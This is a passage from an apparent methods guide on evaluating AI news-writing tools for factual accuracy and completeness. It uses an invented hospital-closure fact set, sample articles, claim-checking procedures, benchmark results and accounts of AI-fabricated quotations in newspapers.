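6. Have graders check every claim, without knowing the writer or whether an article came from a real or a renamed set.

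Step 5 adapts a design from *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026), which swapped real names for fictional ones, or the reverse, in finished texts and left every other word unchanged. This separates the effect of the names from that of the text. In a writing study, the swap also stops graders from recognising the real hospital and using their own memories of it. However, the swap must not correct the writer's errors. If the writer added a real senator who isn't in the file, somebody other than the graders should give her a fictional name and leave her in, so that the mention of her still counts as an unsupported claim.

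The same researchers registered their main comparisons in advance, along with the smallest effect they would consider meaningful. A tester should do this too, or it will be tempting to dismiss any difference afterwards as too small to matter.

Suppose one system makes this many unsupported claims per article:

| Kind of claim | Real sets | Renamed sets | Invented sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside knowledge | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
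| Distortion | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Invention | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Total | 1.2 | 0.7 | 0.6 |

The real and renamed sets contain the same stories, so the difference between 1.2 and 0.7 unsupported claims per article suggests that 0.5 come from memory. The whole difference is in outside knowledge, which supports this. If it were in inventions, memory would be a less obvious cause, because the model might just invent more about people it recognises. The invented sets score close to the renamed ones, so making up the plot has changed little.

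However, the 0.5 is a net figure. Memory might cause 0.2 distortions per article on the real sets, while unfamiliar names cause 0.2 on the renamed ones, as the results of Tighidet and colleagues suggest. The two distortion rates would still be equal, but memory would be responsible for 0.7 unsupported claims per article rather than 0.5.

The tester can check this explanation by withholding the file and seeing which stories the model still remembers. If memory is the cause, those stories should show the largest differences. Tighidet and colleagues tried something similar with one small model, comparing its loss of accuracy on each document with how often the original names appeared in its training data, and found no clear relationship. But a name can appear often in the training data without the model learning the particular facts, so withholding the file is a better check.

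### Rankings and scores

Now suppose that the study covers four systems, and the one above is A:

| System | Real sets | Renamed sets | Invented sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.2 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| B | 1.6 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| C | 2.3 | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| D | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

A, B and C make fewer errors on invented sets than on real ones, but their ranking is the same on both. A newsroom choosing among them could therefore pick the right one using invented sets alone, and could estimate its errors on real stories by adding 0.6 to 0.8 to its invented-set score. This doesn't work for D. Its articles contain a lot of memorized material, so it ranks first on invented sets but third on real ones, and correcting for that would require testing it on real stories.

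When deciding whether invented facts can stand in for real ones, it matters more that both rank systems in the same order than that their average scores match. If three systems made 1, 1.5 and 2 errors per article on real sets and 2, 1.5 and 1 on invented ones, the averages would be equal, but the invented sets would rank the worst system first. The study needs a fair number of systems to establish that the order holds, because three systems would fall into the same order on both kinds of set by chance one time in six, and five only one time in 120.

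The question-answering studies are mildly encouraging. Renaming lowered the accuracy of all nine models that Tighidet and colleagues tested, but only the seventh- and eighth-ranked models changed places. With documents supplied in SynthWorlds, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-OSS-120B changed places, but their scores were close enough that this could be chance. However, the nine models ranged from very small ones to Claude Sonnet 4.6, and models that unequal easily stay in order. A newsroom would be choosing among systems much closer in ability.

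Systems could also rank in the same order on invented and real sets for unsupported claims but not for the choice of facts, where knowing the subject helps most. In that case invented sets would be fine for testing accuracy, but the tester would need real, unpublished material to test news judgement. An editor who wants to know whether one system is good enough to use needs some of that material anyway, because nobody can tell from a ranking how many errors will reach the copy desk. Until somebody runs the three-way study, it makes sense to use mostly invented sets with a few unpublished real ones, and to report the two scores separately.

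## Checking every claim against the fact set

A model given the Ellery file and the news brief might turn in this article. It has 237 words, within the limit of 250.

> Ellery County Hospital will close its maternity ward on 1 March. The next nearest ward is in Corrin, 38 miles away.
>
> The hospital's board voted 5 to 2 on 8 January to close the ward, which opened in 1974.
>
> "We can no longer staff the ward safely at night," said Dana Whitlock, the hospital's chief executive. Board papers show that the ward needs nine night nurses and has five, and that it lost $1.9 million last year.
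>
> The ward delivered 410 babies last year, 180 fewer than five years earlier. Many rural American hospitals have stopped delivering babies.
>
> A nurse-midwife at the hospital, who asked the paper not to name her, said managers may have known by last spring that the ward would close. "I can't prove it," she said. A memo in August told staff that the ward would stay open.
>
> Whitlock would not say when managers first knew, and referred the question to the board's chair, Paul Renner, who has not answered an email or two phone calls.
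>
> The hospital in Corrin will take the 97 women due to give birth at Ellery after the closure. Tessa Marlow, of Ellery, is due on 9 March, eight days after the ward closes.
>
> "I timed the drive on Sunday," she said. "Fifty minutes, and that was without snow."
>
> The board will hold a public meeting at Ellery High School at 7 p.m. on 29 January.

The article contains two distortions, an invented claim and a sentence that the brief forbids. It still reads like a competent local news story, and an editor who skimmed it might well print it.

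### The procedure

1. Split the article into claims. "The hospital's board voted 5 to 2 on 8 January to close the ward" contains three: the board voted to close the ward, the vote was 5 to 2, and it took place on 8 January.
2. Write beside each claim the numbers of the facts it rests on, if there are any.
3. Give the claim the first label that fits, in this order: supported, permitted inference, distortion, outside knowledge, invention.
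4. Rate the severity of each distortion and invention.

For the Ellery article, this gives 40 claims:

| Paragraph | Claims | Facts matched | Claims that are not simply supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1, 4 | None |
| 2 | 4 | 9 | The ward opened in 1974 (invention) |
| 3 | 7 | 5, 12, 13 | Whitlock's words (distortion) |
| 4 | 3 | 2, 3, 8 | 410 births, stated as settled (distortion); 180 fewer (permitted inference); rural hospitals (outside knowledge) |
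| 5 | 6 | 6, 14 | None |
| 6 | 5 | 15, 16 | None |
| 7 | 5 | 10, 17 | Eight days after the closure (permitted inference) |
| 8 | 2 | 17 | None |
| 9 | 4 | 11 | None |

That makes 34 supported claims, two permitted inferences, one piece of outside knowledge, two distortions and one invention. Paragraph 3 has seven claims because an attribution counts as a separate claim. The article could have given the right number of nurses but the wrong source for it.

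The matching in step 2 helps an AI checker as well as a person, since *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness* found that accuracy depends partly on how the evidence is organised in the prompt. But the checker needs every fact on the subject, not only the closest match. A checker that stops at fact 2, which gives 410 births, will pass that figure and miss the state's count of 462 in fact 8.

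The order of the labels in step 3 matters in a few cases. Nothing in the file supports 1974, so that year is an invention. If the article had given 1962, it would have applied the hospital's opening date to the ward, which is a distortion. The fall of 180 births is also difficult to label because it relies on the same disputed count as the 410. The subtraction is correct and both figures come from the hospital, so it makes sense to accept the result and penalize the missing attribution only once.

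Severity needs its own rating because the label doesn't determine it: an invented detail can be trivial, while a distortion can get a newspaper sued. *Not Wrong, But Untrue* (Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos, 2025) uses a three-step scale of mild for questionable details added to correct information, moderate for plausible falsehoods, and alarming for fabrication or a fundamentally distorted account. An editor may find it easier to ask what the newspaper would do if it found the error after publication. It would probably leave the bare 410 uncorrected. It would print a correction for 1974 and for Whitlock's words, and it would call a lawyer if the article had claimed that managers "knew by the spring".

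### FActScore, VeriScore and the closed file

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, asked three AI systems for short biographies, split each one into "atomic facts" and checked each fact against Wikipedia. Whole sentences were too coarse a unit, because about 40 per cent of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported facts with unsupported ones. Wikipedia supported 58 per cent of ChatGPT's facts.

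The paper states three assumptions behind the score: nobody could dispute whether the source supports a fact, all facts matter equally, and the source doesn't contradict itself. Biographies checked against Wikipedia come reasonably close to meeting them. A reporter's file meets none of them, because people can argue about what the nurse's remark supports, the closing date matters far more than the number of beds, and the hospital and the state disagree about the births.

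*VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) adapts the method to text that contains more than plain facts, such as an explanation comparing a plant pigment to a superhero's cape. The system extracts only verifiable claims, using neighbouring sentences to replace pronouns such as "she" with names, and checks each claim against Google results. When people checked 320 claims in the same way, they found 55 per cent supported and under 3 per cent contradicted. The search results were inconclusive for the other 42 per cent.

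A closed file removes that last category, because any claim the file doesn't back up counts as unsupported. The score also no longer depends on the search engine. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) compared five ways of training models to be more accurate and found that changing the evidence source or the AI judge changed the scores more than any of the five methods did.

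Splitting an article into claims causes problems whatever reference the claims are checked against. Song and colleagues criticise an earlier tool that broke one sentence about a museum into four overlapping claims, beginning with "Longwood House is a place." Trivial claims like this are always supported, so they inflate the score. If a splitter added 20 of them to the Ellery article's total, the four problem claims would fall from 10 per cent of the total to under 7, with no change to the article. Every article in a test therefore needs the same splitter, and reporting errors per article alongside the percentage also helps.

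A splitter can also create an error. If it turns "managers may have known by last spring" into "managers knew" and "this was last spring", the checker will find a distortion that isn't in the article. Newer tools try to prevent this. *TriQua* (2026) keeps qualifiers attached to the facts they qualify. Claimify, the tool in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025), identifies sentences that have several plausible readings even in context. In a test of news writing, those sentences should go to a person, who may decide that the ambiguity is the writer's fault.

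### Hard cases

Most claims in a news story take seconds to label. These sentences, from other possible articles about Ellery, take longer:

| Sentence | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "Births on the ward have fallen sharply." | Permitted inference | The hospital's count fell by 31 per cent in five years |
| "Births on the ward have collapsed." | Distortion | Most readers would imagine a much bigger fall |
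| "After losing $1.9 million last year, the ward will close." | Distortion | It implies that money was the reason, but Whitlock's reason was staffing |
| "Tessa Marlow, one of the 97 women who must now go to Corrin" | Invention | No entry places Marlow among the 97 |
| "A goose in glasses looks down the corridor." | Supported | The mural and the glasses are in the feature notes, and nobody will think the goose can see |
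| "The ward is already a ghost town." | Distortion | Two of its six rooms had patients |
| "Steam rose from the nurse's soup." | Invention | The notes mention soup but no steam |

Vague words such as "sharply" are hard to check because they have no exact meaning to compare with the file. One workable test is to show the sentence to somebody who hasn't read the file and ask what figure they would expect. If they guess a fall of a quarter or a third and the file's figure is close to that, "sharply" is fair. "Collapsed" would distort the same figure if it made people guess 80 per cent.

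Splitting an article into separate claims hides implied causes. "The ward lost $1.9 million last year" and "the ward will close" are both supported, so a checker who sees them separately will pass both and miss the "after" that joined them and suggested that the loss led to the closure. The money may well have influenced the board, but the file doesn't show that it did. Once the claims are labeled, someone has to reread the whole article and add to the list anything it implies without stating.

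The sentence about Marlow combines fact 10, which covers the 97 women due to give birth at Ellery, with fact 17, which gives Marlow's due date and home town. Neither fact establishes that she was one of the 97. Most human reporters would assume she was, and they'd probably be right, but she might have planned all along to have the baby in Corrin or at home. Where she planned to give birth belongs in the brief's list of questions for the reporter.

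In features, it helps to separate a figure of speech from the information it carries. If an article says a painted goose is looking at something, a checker can ignore that. But calling the ward a "ghost town" tells readers that it is empty, which is false.

In work of this kind, models seem to go wrong most often when they interpret their sources. Hagar and colleagues gave three AI tools up to 300 documents about the legal fight over TikTok and asked them the sort of questions a reporter would. Of 40 answers, 12 contained at least one hallucination. The tools described documents in ways the text didn't justify, such as calling an article "written for a general audience", and they presented one person's opinion as fact. Few of the hallucinations were made-up names or numbers. One researcher did all the labelling, the sample is small and the tools date from the summer of 2025, so the 30 per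 cent rate is not a reliable estimate for today's tools. The kinds of error are still a good guide to what a checker should look for.

### Quotations

On 14 April 2026 The New York Times quoted Pierre Poilievre, the leader of Canada's Conservatives, attacking members of parliament who had switched parties. The supposed quotation, which Tobitt (2026) prints in full in *AI in journalism*, called them "turncoats" and challenged them to resign that night and fight by-elections the next day. According to *The New York Times Published an A.I.-Fabricated Quote Attributed to Pierre Poilievre*, the quotation ran on page A7 and stayed on the website until the paper corrected it on 1 May.

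Poilievre hadn't made the remark. The paper's editors explained in a note, which the programmer Willison (2026) reproduced on his blog, that it was an "A.I.-generated summary of his views" that the tool had presented as a quotation. They added, "The reporter should have checked the accuracy of what the A.I. tool returned." In the speech that the article now quotes, Poilievre proposed letting constituents petition to remove such members. The false quotation changed both his proposal and his tone, and it was attributed to a speech in March instead of the one in April.

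Anyone who checked only whether the remark sounded like Poilievre would have passed it, because he does object to members who switch parties. Quotations therefore need a separate procedure with three checks.

The first check is for an exact match, which a simple program does better than a language model. The program searches the fact set for the exact words between each pair of quotation marks, ignoring only differences such as curly or straight quotation marks. In the Ellery article, it finds "I can't prove it" and both of Marlow's remarks, and it rejects Whitlock's. She said "We could not staff the ward safely at night," but the article changes "could not" to "can no longer", which is smoother and suggests that night staffing used to be safe. Her words leave open how long the problem had lasted.

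Then the checker compares the speaker in the article with the speaker in the file. This is quick, but a program that only matches words will miss swapped speakers.

A person has to do the third check, for fair context. "We could not staff the ward safely" is an exact fragment of Whitlock's sentence, but on its own it makes the ward sound dangerous all day. An article that quoted the nurse's "They may have known by the spring" but dropped "I can't prove it" would also pass the first two checks. The Ellery article handles this well. It keeps the "may" when it paraphrases her allegation, then quotes the caveat.

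Other publications have had similar trouble. Tobitt records that the Danish newspaper Berlingske suspended a journalist in May 2026 over an article with fabricated quotations. An AI tool was supposed to summarise what experts had said in an earlier Berlingske article, but nobody had given it that article, so it made up the results. A tester should therefore confirm that the model received the fact set. A reporter also found quotations he couldn't verify in 15 of 53 blog posts by Peter Vandermeersch, a former newspaper editor and chief executive. Vandermeersch had worked from AI summaries of reports and said he "wrongly put words into people's mouths".

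In all three cases, an AI put quotation marks around a summary. The Cleveland desk's editor also named quotations as the AI's most frequent error. These accounts don't give an error rate, because nobody counts the correct quotations, but the exact-match check takes almost no effort to run.

### Numbers

Searching the file for a number is a poor way to check a claim, because the number may be there but refer to something else. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) hand-labelled 256 numerical claims from papers that AI agents had written about their own experiments. About four in five of the unsupported numbers were in the agent's files but belonged to a different experiment, measure or run. A check that looked only for the value accepted 87 to 95 per cent of these misplaced numbers.

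News articles are shorter and their files much smaller, so the share may differ. But the same mistake is easy to make with Ellery, because the file contains 1962 as the hospital's opening date and 462 as the state's count. The checker should therefore write out what each number measures, for whom, over what period and on whose authority, and compare this with the entry.

A grader needs to recalculate any figure that isn't in the file. The fall of 180 births is 590 minus 410, and "eight days after the ward closes" is the gap between 1 March and 9 March. Percentages go wrong more often, usually because the writer divides by the wrong number. Births fell by 31 per cent, which is 180 divided by 590. Dividing by 410 gives 44 per cent, which is how much higher births were five years earlier.

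A correct calculation can still mislead. An article could divide the $1.9 million loss by 410 births and report that the ward lost about $4,600 for every baby it delivered. With the state's count of 462 births, the loss is about $4,100 per baby. The writer can use either figure if the article names the source of the birth count. Without that source, the figure has the same fault as an unattributed count of 410.

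Software can help here, provided that a person looks at what it flags. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) reports a large test of a rule in a commercial checking system that compared the numbers in a claim with those in its source. The rule rejected 107 supported claims and caught 29 unsupported ones. Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a stricter program that approves a number only if the surrounding words point to the right source. People agreed with 78 of its 85 approvals, but it approved only about a quarter of the claims, and more than half of the rest were also traceable. A person should check any unapproved number before counting it as an error.

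### Attribution

A checker has to decide whether a statement needs a source, whether the article names the right one, and whether the article preserves the strength of what that source said. Allegations, opinions, and disputed figures all need a source. The choice of verb also matters, because writing that Whitlock "admitted" the staffing problem would have implied that she had been hiding it.

The Ellery article does this fairly well apart from the 410. It credits the board papers, keeps the nurse's "may" and describes her as the brief requires.

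How much of this can a model check? Vincent, Shi and Fang (2026), in *LLM Performance Benchmark for Journalistic Source Annotations*, tested 13 models at Santa Clara University. Trained students had marked 645 sourced statements in 43 published news articles, recording five things about each:

- the statement itself
- the type of source, such as a named person, a document or an anonymous source
- the source's name
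- the source's title
- the "source justification", meaning the text that explains why this source is in the story

For Marlow, the justification is that she lives in Ellery and is due to give birth just after the closure.

The models did well on type, name and title, mostly scoring between 80 and 93 per cent. Finding the sourced statements was harder. According to the full scores in the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics' *Detecting Journalistic Sourcing at Scale* (2026), only Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 84 per cent, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at 80, reached the researchers' threshold for practical use. The highest score on justification was 56 per cent, by Claude 4 Sonnet, which found only 77 per cent of the statements.

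The 56 per cent may be partly due to an unclear definition. Vincent and colleagues introduced "source justification" and call it "a new and less understood term". The justification can appear anywhere in a story, and two careful readers might disagree about where it starts and stops. The models are also old, and newer ones may do better. For now, a tester could let a model draft the list of sources and titles, then have a person add the statements it missed and decide whether the article explains why each source is worth hearing.

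### What the Ellery article scores

The article has 36 claims that are supported or follow from the file. Whether that is 90 per cent or something higher depends on the sentence about rural hospitals:

| Rule for outside knowledge | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| It counts as an error | 36 of 40 | 90 per cent |
| It doesn't count at all | 36 of 39 | 92.3 per cent |
| It counts as correct if true | 37 of 40 | 92.5 per cent |

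The difference is small here because there is only one such claim. Suppose a second article, also with 40 claims, contains six true statements from outside the file, one invention and no distortions. It scores 82.5 per cent, below the first article, if outside knowledge counts as an error, but 97.5 per cent, well above the first article, if true statements are acceptable.

Since the brief forbids added facts, the first rule is right for this test. But an editor may mind a true sentence of context much less than an altered quotation, so the tester should publish the number of outside claims separately and let readers apply their own rule. None of these scores covers what the article left out, which needs its own measure.

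### FACTS Grounding

The best-known public test of whether models stick to a supplied document is Google's FACTS Grounding. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes its 1,719 tasks, half of them kept private. Each task combines a document from the web, a request written by a person and an instruction to use only the document. The documents average about 2,500 tokens (the word fragments that models read) and run to as many as 32,000. The tasks include summarizing, rewriting and answering questions. The team removed creative-writing tasks, so none of the remaining ones resembles writing a feature article.

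AI judges first disqualify any response that doesn't really answer the request, because a vague sentence or two could otherwise pass by avoiding errors. They then pass a response only if every claim that needs support has it. The Ellery article would fail on 1974 alone. This is much harsher than scoring each claim separately. If each of 40 claims independently had a 98 per cent chance of being supported, only about 45 per cent of articles would pass.

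*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) kept the tasks and replaced the judges with Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5. In its December 2025 results, Gemini 2.5 Pro came first with 74.2 per cent. Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro scored between 69 and 70, Claude 4.5 Opus got 62.1 and GPT-5.1 got 50. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 therefore scored lower than the older Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.

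The judges make many mistakes. On 320 responses that people had also graded, Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed with them 76 per cent of the time and GPT-5 72 per cent. People had passed about 79 per cent of the responses, so a judge that passed everything would have agreed with them more often than either model did, while catching none of the bad responses. The published rates imply that Gemini 2.5 Flash caught 33 of the 68 bad responses and wrongly failed 42 of the 252 good ones, while GPT-5 caught 46 and wrongly failed 69.

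If the judges made mistakes at these rates on every model, a flawless model would score only about 78 per cent, and the leader's 74.2 would be close to perfect. A model whose every response was bad would still score about 42. OpenAI's o3 and o4 mini scored 36 and 29, so the rates can't be the same for all models unless disqualified responses explain the low scores. Either way, the scores are better for ranking models than for measuring how often they make things up.

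The judge's instructions can matter more than the choice of judge. Jacovi and colleagues tried seven prompts on an earlier set of judges. GPT-4o let through 98 per cent of the bad responses with one prompt and 32 per cent with another.

### How well automatic checkers do on single claims

Checking one claim at a time is easier than judging a whole response. The main public benchmark, LLM-AggreFact, has 29,320 human-labelled claims from 11 collections. It scores checkers by balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of supported claims a checker accepts and the share of unsupported claims it catches. In November 2026, Hobbs and Hinson reported a score of 79.5 per cent for their own system, GauntletScore, level with the best on the leaderboard. They sell the system, but have released its verdict on every claim so that others can check the score.

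Full-length news articles, checked against summaries of several sentences, are the collection closest to this task. One of the commercial models inside GauntletScore, which the paper calls Reader A, shows how a single model does:

| Checker and material | Supported claims accepted | Unsupported claims caught |
|---|---|---|
| GauntletScore, average of 11 collections | 81.9% | 77.2% |
| GauntletScore, news articles | 95.0% | 57.9% |
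| Reader A alone, news articles | 97.4% | 36.8% |

On news, one of the best checkers available misses about four in ten unsupported claims. The news collection had only 57 such claims, so the true rate could be much higher or lower. Several of the errors that GauntletScore caught and Reader A missed were single wrong details in otherwise correct summaries. Reading one sentence at a time exposed them, which is a good reason to split articles before any model checks them.

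Checkers may also be least accurate on the claims that matter most. Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, had six models check 1,913 claims from AI answers to questions about misleading posts on Japanese social media. All six were less accurate on claims that answered the question directly than on supplementary ones. Checking a news story is a different task, but it would be sensible to have a person check every claim based on an essential fact, regardless of the software's result.

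Models still make enough errors to justify checking every claim. Hobbs and Hinson cite a leaderboard by the company Vectara, which measures how often models hallucinate when they summarise documents. In October 2026 the rates for the latest models by Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI ranged from 6.5 to 19.2 per cent. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had a rate of 12.1 per cent, compared with 7 per cent for the much older Gemini 2.5 Pro.

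### Why many flags are false, and how to correct the rate

Even a checker much better than these will raise many false alarms if most claims are sound. Suppose 50 of 1,000 claims are bad, in about 25 articles the length of the Ellery one. A checker that catches 80 per cent of bad claims and wrongly flags 3 per cent of sound ones would flag 40 bad claims and about 29 sound ones, so about 42 per cent of its flags would be false.

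A checker with GauntletScore's rates on news would flag about 29 of the bad claims and 47.5 of the good ones, so a higher share of its flags, 62 per cent, would be false.

A person can deal with this by reviewing the flagged claims. In the first example that means reading about 70 claims instead of 1,000, but it leaves ten bad claims among the 930 or so unflagged ones. An honest report also needs an estimate of how many bad claims were missed, which requires a person to check a random sample of the unflagged claims.

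If the tester only wants the overall error rate, there is a formula for it. The checker flagged 6.85 per cent of claims when the true rate was 5, and the gap is predictable. Call the true error rate *e*, the share of bad claims that the checker catches *c*, and the share of good claims that it wrongly flags *a*. The share of all claims that it flags, *f*, is then

*f* = *ce* + *a*(1 − *e*)

and solving for *e* gives

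*e* = (*f* − *a*) / (*c* − *a*)

In the example, this is (0.0685 − 0.03) / (0.80 − 0.03) = 0.05. The formula dates from 1978 and has long been used to correct the results of imperfect screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to AI judges and adds a confidence interval.

The interval matters because the tester has to estimate *a* and *c* from a calibration set, a sample of claims that people have labelled and the checker has judged. With 200 good claims and 50 bad ones in that set, Lee and colleagues' method gives the 5 per cent estimate a 95 per cent interval of about 1 to 9 per cent. Most of that uncertainty comes from the false-flag rate, because when errors are rare, nearly every claim is good and could be falsely flagged. Extra labelling effort should therefore go mainly to good claims, which are also easier to find.

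The formula can give a negative corrected error rate, for example when the checker flags 2 per cent of claims but has a false-flag rate of 3 per cent. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), three of four corrected rates for one collection of films were negative because the researchers had only three labelled examples of one kind. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) sets such results to zero, which is reasonable as long as the report also gives the interval. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) explains a different problem, caused by a weak checker. When *c* is close to *a*, the formula divides by a number near zero, so a small change in the sample produces a huge change in the answer.

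It also assumes that the checker makes mistakes at the same rates on everything it reads, which is risky when comparing systems. Suppose the checker flags 6.85 per cent of claims from each of two systems, but it wrongly flags 3 per cent of the first system's good claims and 5 per cent of the second's, because the second paraphrases more freely. The second system's true error rate is then about 2.5 per cent, half that of the first. A tester who used one calibration set for both would conclude that they were equally accurate, so each system needs some labelled claims of its own.

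## Did the article use the right facts?

A claim checker would find nothing wrong with this version of the Ellery story:

> Ellery County Hospital will close its maternity ward on 1 March. The hospital opened in 1962 and has 64 beds. Its board meets in the hospital cafeteria.

Every claim in the article is in the file, so it scores 100 per cent for accuracy. The 237-word article with the invented opening year and the altered quotation scored 90, but it would be much more useful to a pregnant reader. She would learn which hospital will take her, how far away it is and when she can question the board.

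### Harmless, weak and misleading omissions

With 250 words for 24 facts, every Ellery writer has to leave something out. Readers don't need to know about the 64 beds. Leaving out the public meeting is weak selection, because readers lose something useful, but it doesn't make them believe anything false. An omission is misleading if the missing fact would change what readers conclude from the facts in the article.

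Suppose the board's chair, Paul Renner, had flatly denied the nurse-midwife's allegation, and the article quoted her but not him. Every sentence could be accurate, and readers would still think the hospital accepted the allegation. The hospital's figures show births falling 31 per cent in five years, but the state counted 52 more births last year than the hospital did. An article that gives only the hospital's count would also mislead readers, by making the fall look more certain than it is.

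Britain's press regulator, the Independent Press Standards Organisation (IPSO), treats a missing denial as a breach of its accuracy rules. The trade publication Press Gazette had to report a ruling against itself after it printed an allegation that a former councillor had admitted a sexual offence at a council meeting. The article left out his denial that he had made any such admission. IPSO said it couldn't establish what he had said and that the press was free to report the allegation, but it still found the article "significantly misleading" because readers would think he accepted having made the admission. The article included his general comment about the older allegations, but that didn't answer this one. Press Gazette also covered a ruling against the Sun on Sunday, which had never asked a man to respond to a "serious and specific claim" about him. A grader should therefore credit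 a reply only if it addresses the particular charge.

A writer doesn't have to include every fact that helps the accused. A mining company complained that a BBC Radio Ulster programme had implied the company was guilty of a crime, although the environment agency had found no evidence to support a prosecution. The broadcasting regulator, Ofcom, rejected the complaint and found that the programme hadn't unfairly omitted material facts.

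For figures, the UK's Office for Statistics Regulation (OSR, 2024) has a useful test, which asks whether people who hear a statistic will probably come away believing something the relevant evidence doesn't support. OSR first considered what the speaker intended, but found intention too difficult and subjective to judge. The test suits AI because nobody has to decide what a model meant to do. OSR's *Misleadingness* also lists a warning sign that fits Ellery well: choosing one measure to support a claim when related measures don't support it. In its example, somebody used police crime records when a more reliable survey supported a different conclusion.

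Readers are bad at noticing what an article leaves out. In *The illusion of information adequacy*, Gehlbach, Robinson and Fletcher (2024) had 1,261 people read about a school that was running out of water and decide whether it should merge with another. Some read three arguments for merging, three against and a neutral point. The rest read the neutral point and only one side's arguments. The people who read one side thought their information was just as adequate as those who read both, and were slightly more confident in their decisions. About 55 per cent of those who read both sides recommended a merger, compared with roughly 88 per cent of those who read only the arguments for it and 23 per cent of those who read only the arguments against. Asking readers whether an article seems complete therefore won't reveal a misleading omission.

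A better method is to compare what people believe after reading the article with what they believe after reading the file. In *What's Left Unsaid?*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) used AI models to make a similar comparison for news previews, the headline and picture that people see on social media. The models described what a reader would conclude from the preview and then from the full article, and labelled the preview misleading if the two conclusions differed substantially. For Ellery, one person could read only the article and another the whole file, and both could answer questions such as whether the hospital accepts the nurse's account. Wherever their answers differ, the grader looks for a fact the article left out.

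A model may miss many of these differences. In a test of 1,000 previews, half of them misleading, the small open model Qwen3-VL-8B caught 42 per cent of the misleading ones, while the larger Qwen3-VL-235B caught 76 per cent. A version of the small model that reasons before answering caught 71 per cent, but it also flagged 32 per cent of the fair previews as misleading. The test probably excluded the hardest cases, because the team kept only previews on which two labelling models agreed.

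Omitted replies and competing figures deserve the closest look. In *Reasoning About the Unsaid*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) had a model sort omissions from 1,000 English and Chinese news items into eight types. Missing viewpoints and comparative figures were more common in misinformation than in real news, which more often simplified complex issues. Models both found and sorted the omissions, so the results do little more than suggest where to look.

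### GAMUT

*Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (Chen, Feizollahi and colleagues, Meta, 2026) describes the fullest method for grading completeness. Its benchmark, GAMUT, has 1,813 questions about photographed objects, such as what a dish is and how cooks prepare it. Most of the photographs come from smart glasses. The models write answers of several paragraphs, not articles, and they don't get a file of facts to work from.

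The method deals with a problem that anyone writing a marking scheme will recognise. An editor thinks in requirements like "we need at least two local voices", but an AI judge is more consistent when it answers narrow yes-or-no questions. GAMUT therefore has the setter describe a good answer as structured criteria, and then applies fixed rules to turn them into a flat list of checks. There are five types of criterion:

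| Type | How it becomes checks | Ellery example |
|---|---|---|
| Simple knowledge: one fact | One check | The ward closes on 1 March |
| Strict list: every item is necessary | One check per item | The date, time and place of the public meeting |
| Flexible list: enough items from a pool | "At least N of these", plus bonus checks one tier lower | At least two of five voices |
| Process: steps in a meaningful order | One check per step, plus checks on the order | The August memo, the board's vote, the closure |
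| Relationship: a link or contrast | One check for the related thing and one for each aspect of the link | If managers knew by the spring, the August memo misled staff |

Each check belongs to one of three tiers, which match essential, valuable and background. The judge decides whether the answer meets the check, partly meets it, misses it or contradicts it. "About 40 miles" would meet a check for the 38 miles to Corrin, "some distance away" would partly meet it, and "83 miles" would contradict it. The score for a tier is

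*s* = (*M* + 0.5*P* − 2*C*) / (*M* + *P* + *S* + 2*C*)

where *M*, *P*, *S* and *C* are the numbers of checks met, partly met, missing and contradicted. A contradiction subtracts two points from the top and counts as two checks on the bottom, so a confident falsehood costs more than silence. The score runs from −1, if the answer contradicts everything, to 1. The total is a weighted average, with 0.6 for the essential tier, 0.3 for valuable and 0.1 for background. Chen and colleagues chose these weights so that covering only the essentials would earn roughly a passing score.

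The best of 14 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 58.7 per cent. It omitted what 29 per cent of the checks required and contradicted only 4 per cent. Some of the omissions came from failing to recognise the object, since the model's score rose to 73.7 per cent when the question named it. Claude Opus 4.8, as a second judge, ranked the models in the same order. However, Gemini 3.1 Pro had also drafted the questions and criteria, which people then revised. This may have given it an advantage that changing the judge wouldn't remove.

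### Scoring the hospital story

The Ellery set has six essential facts, ten valuable ones and eight background ones, and in the simplest version each fact becomes one check. Suppose another model's article leaves out the public meeting and Tessa Marlow. It reports that Renner hasn't replied, but not what the reporter asked him about. It also states the hospital's count of 410 births as fact, without attributing it, which earns half credit for the hospital's figure and contradicts the state's 462. From the background facts, it uses the hospital's opening year and the twins born in the elevator.

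| Tier | Met | Partly met | Missing | Contradicted | Tier score | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essential | 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 5/6 = 0.83 | 0.6 | 0.500 |
| Valuable | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 5/11 = 0.45 | 0.3 | 0.136 |
| Background | 2 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 2/8 = 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.025 |
| Total | | | | | | | 0.66 |

Adding "according to the hospital" after the 410 would have raised the total to 0.75, because the article would then merely omit the state's figure. By the same method, the 237-word article scores 0.78 and the three-sentence one scores 0.14. This ranking is much more sensible than the one based on accuracy scores.

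The disputed birth count lowers both scores, because it counts as a distortion in the accuracy score and also carries a penalty in the completeness score. If the tester publishes the two scores together, it makes sense to treat contradicted checks as missing when calculating completeness, which would bring this article to 0.735. If completeness is the only score, the penalty should stay.

### Should background facts count?

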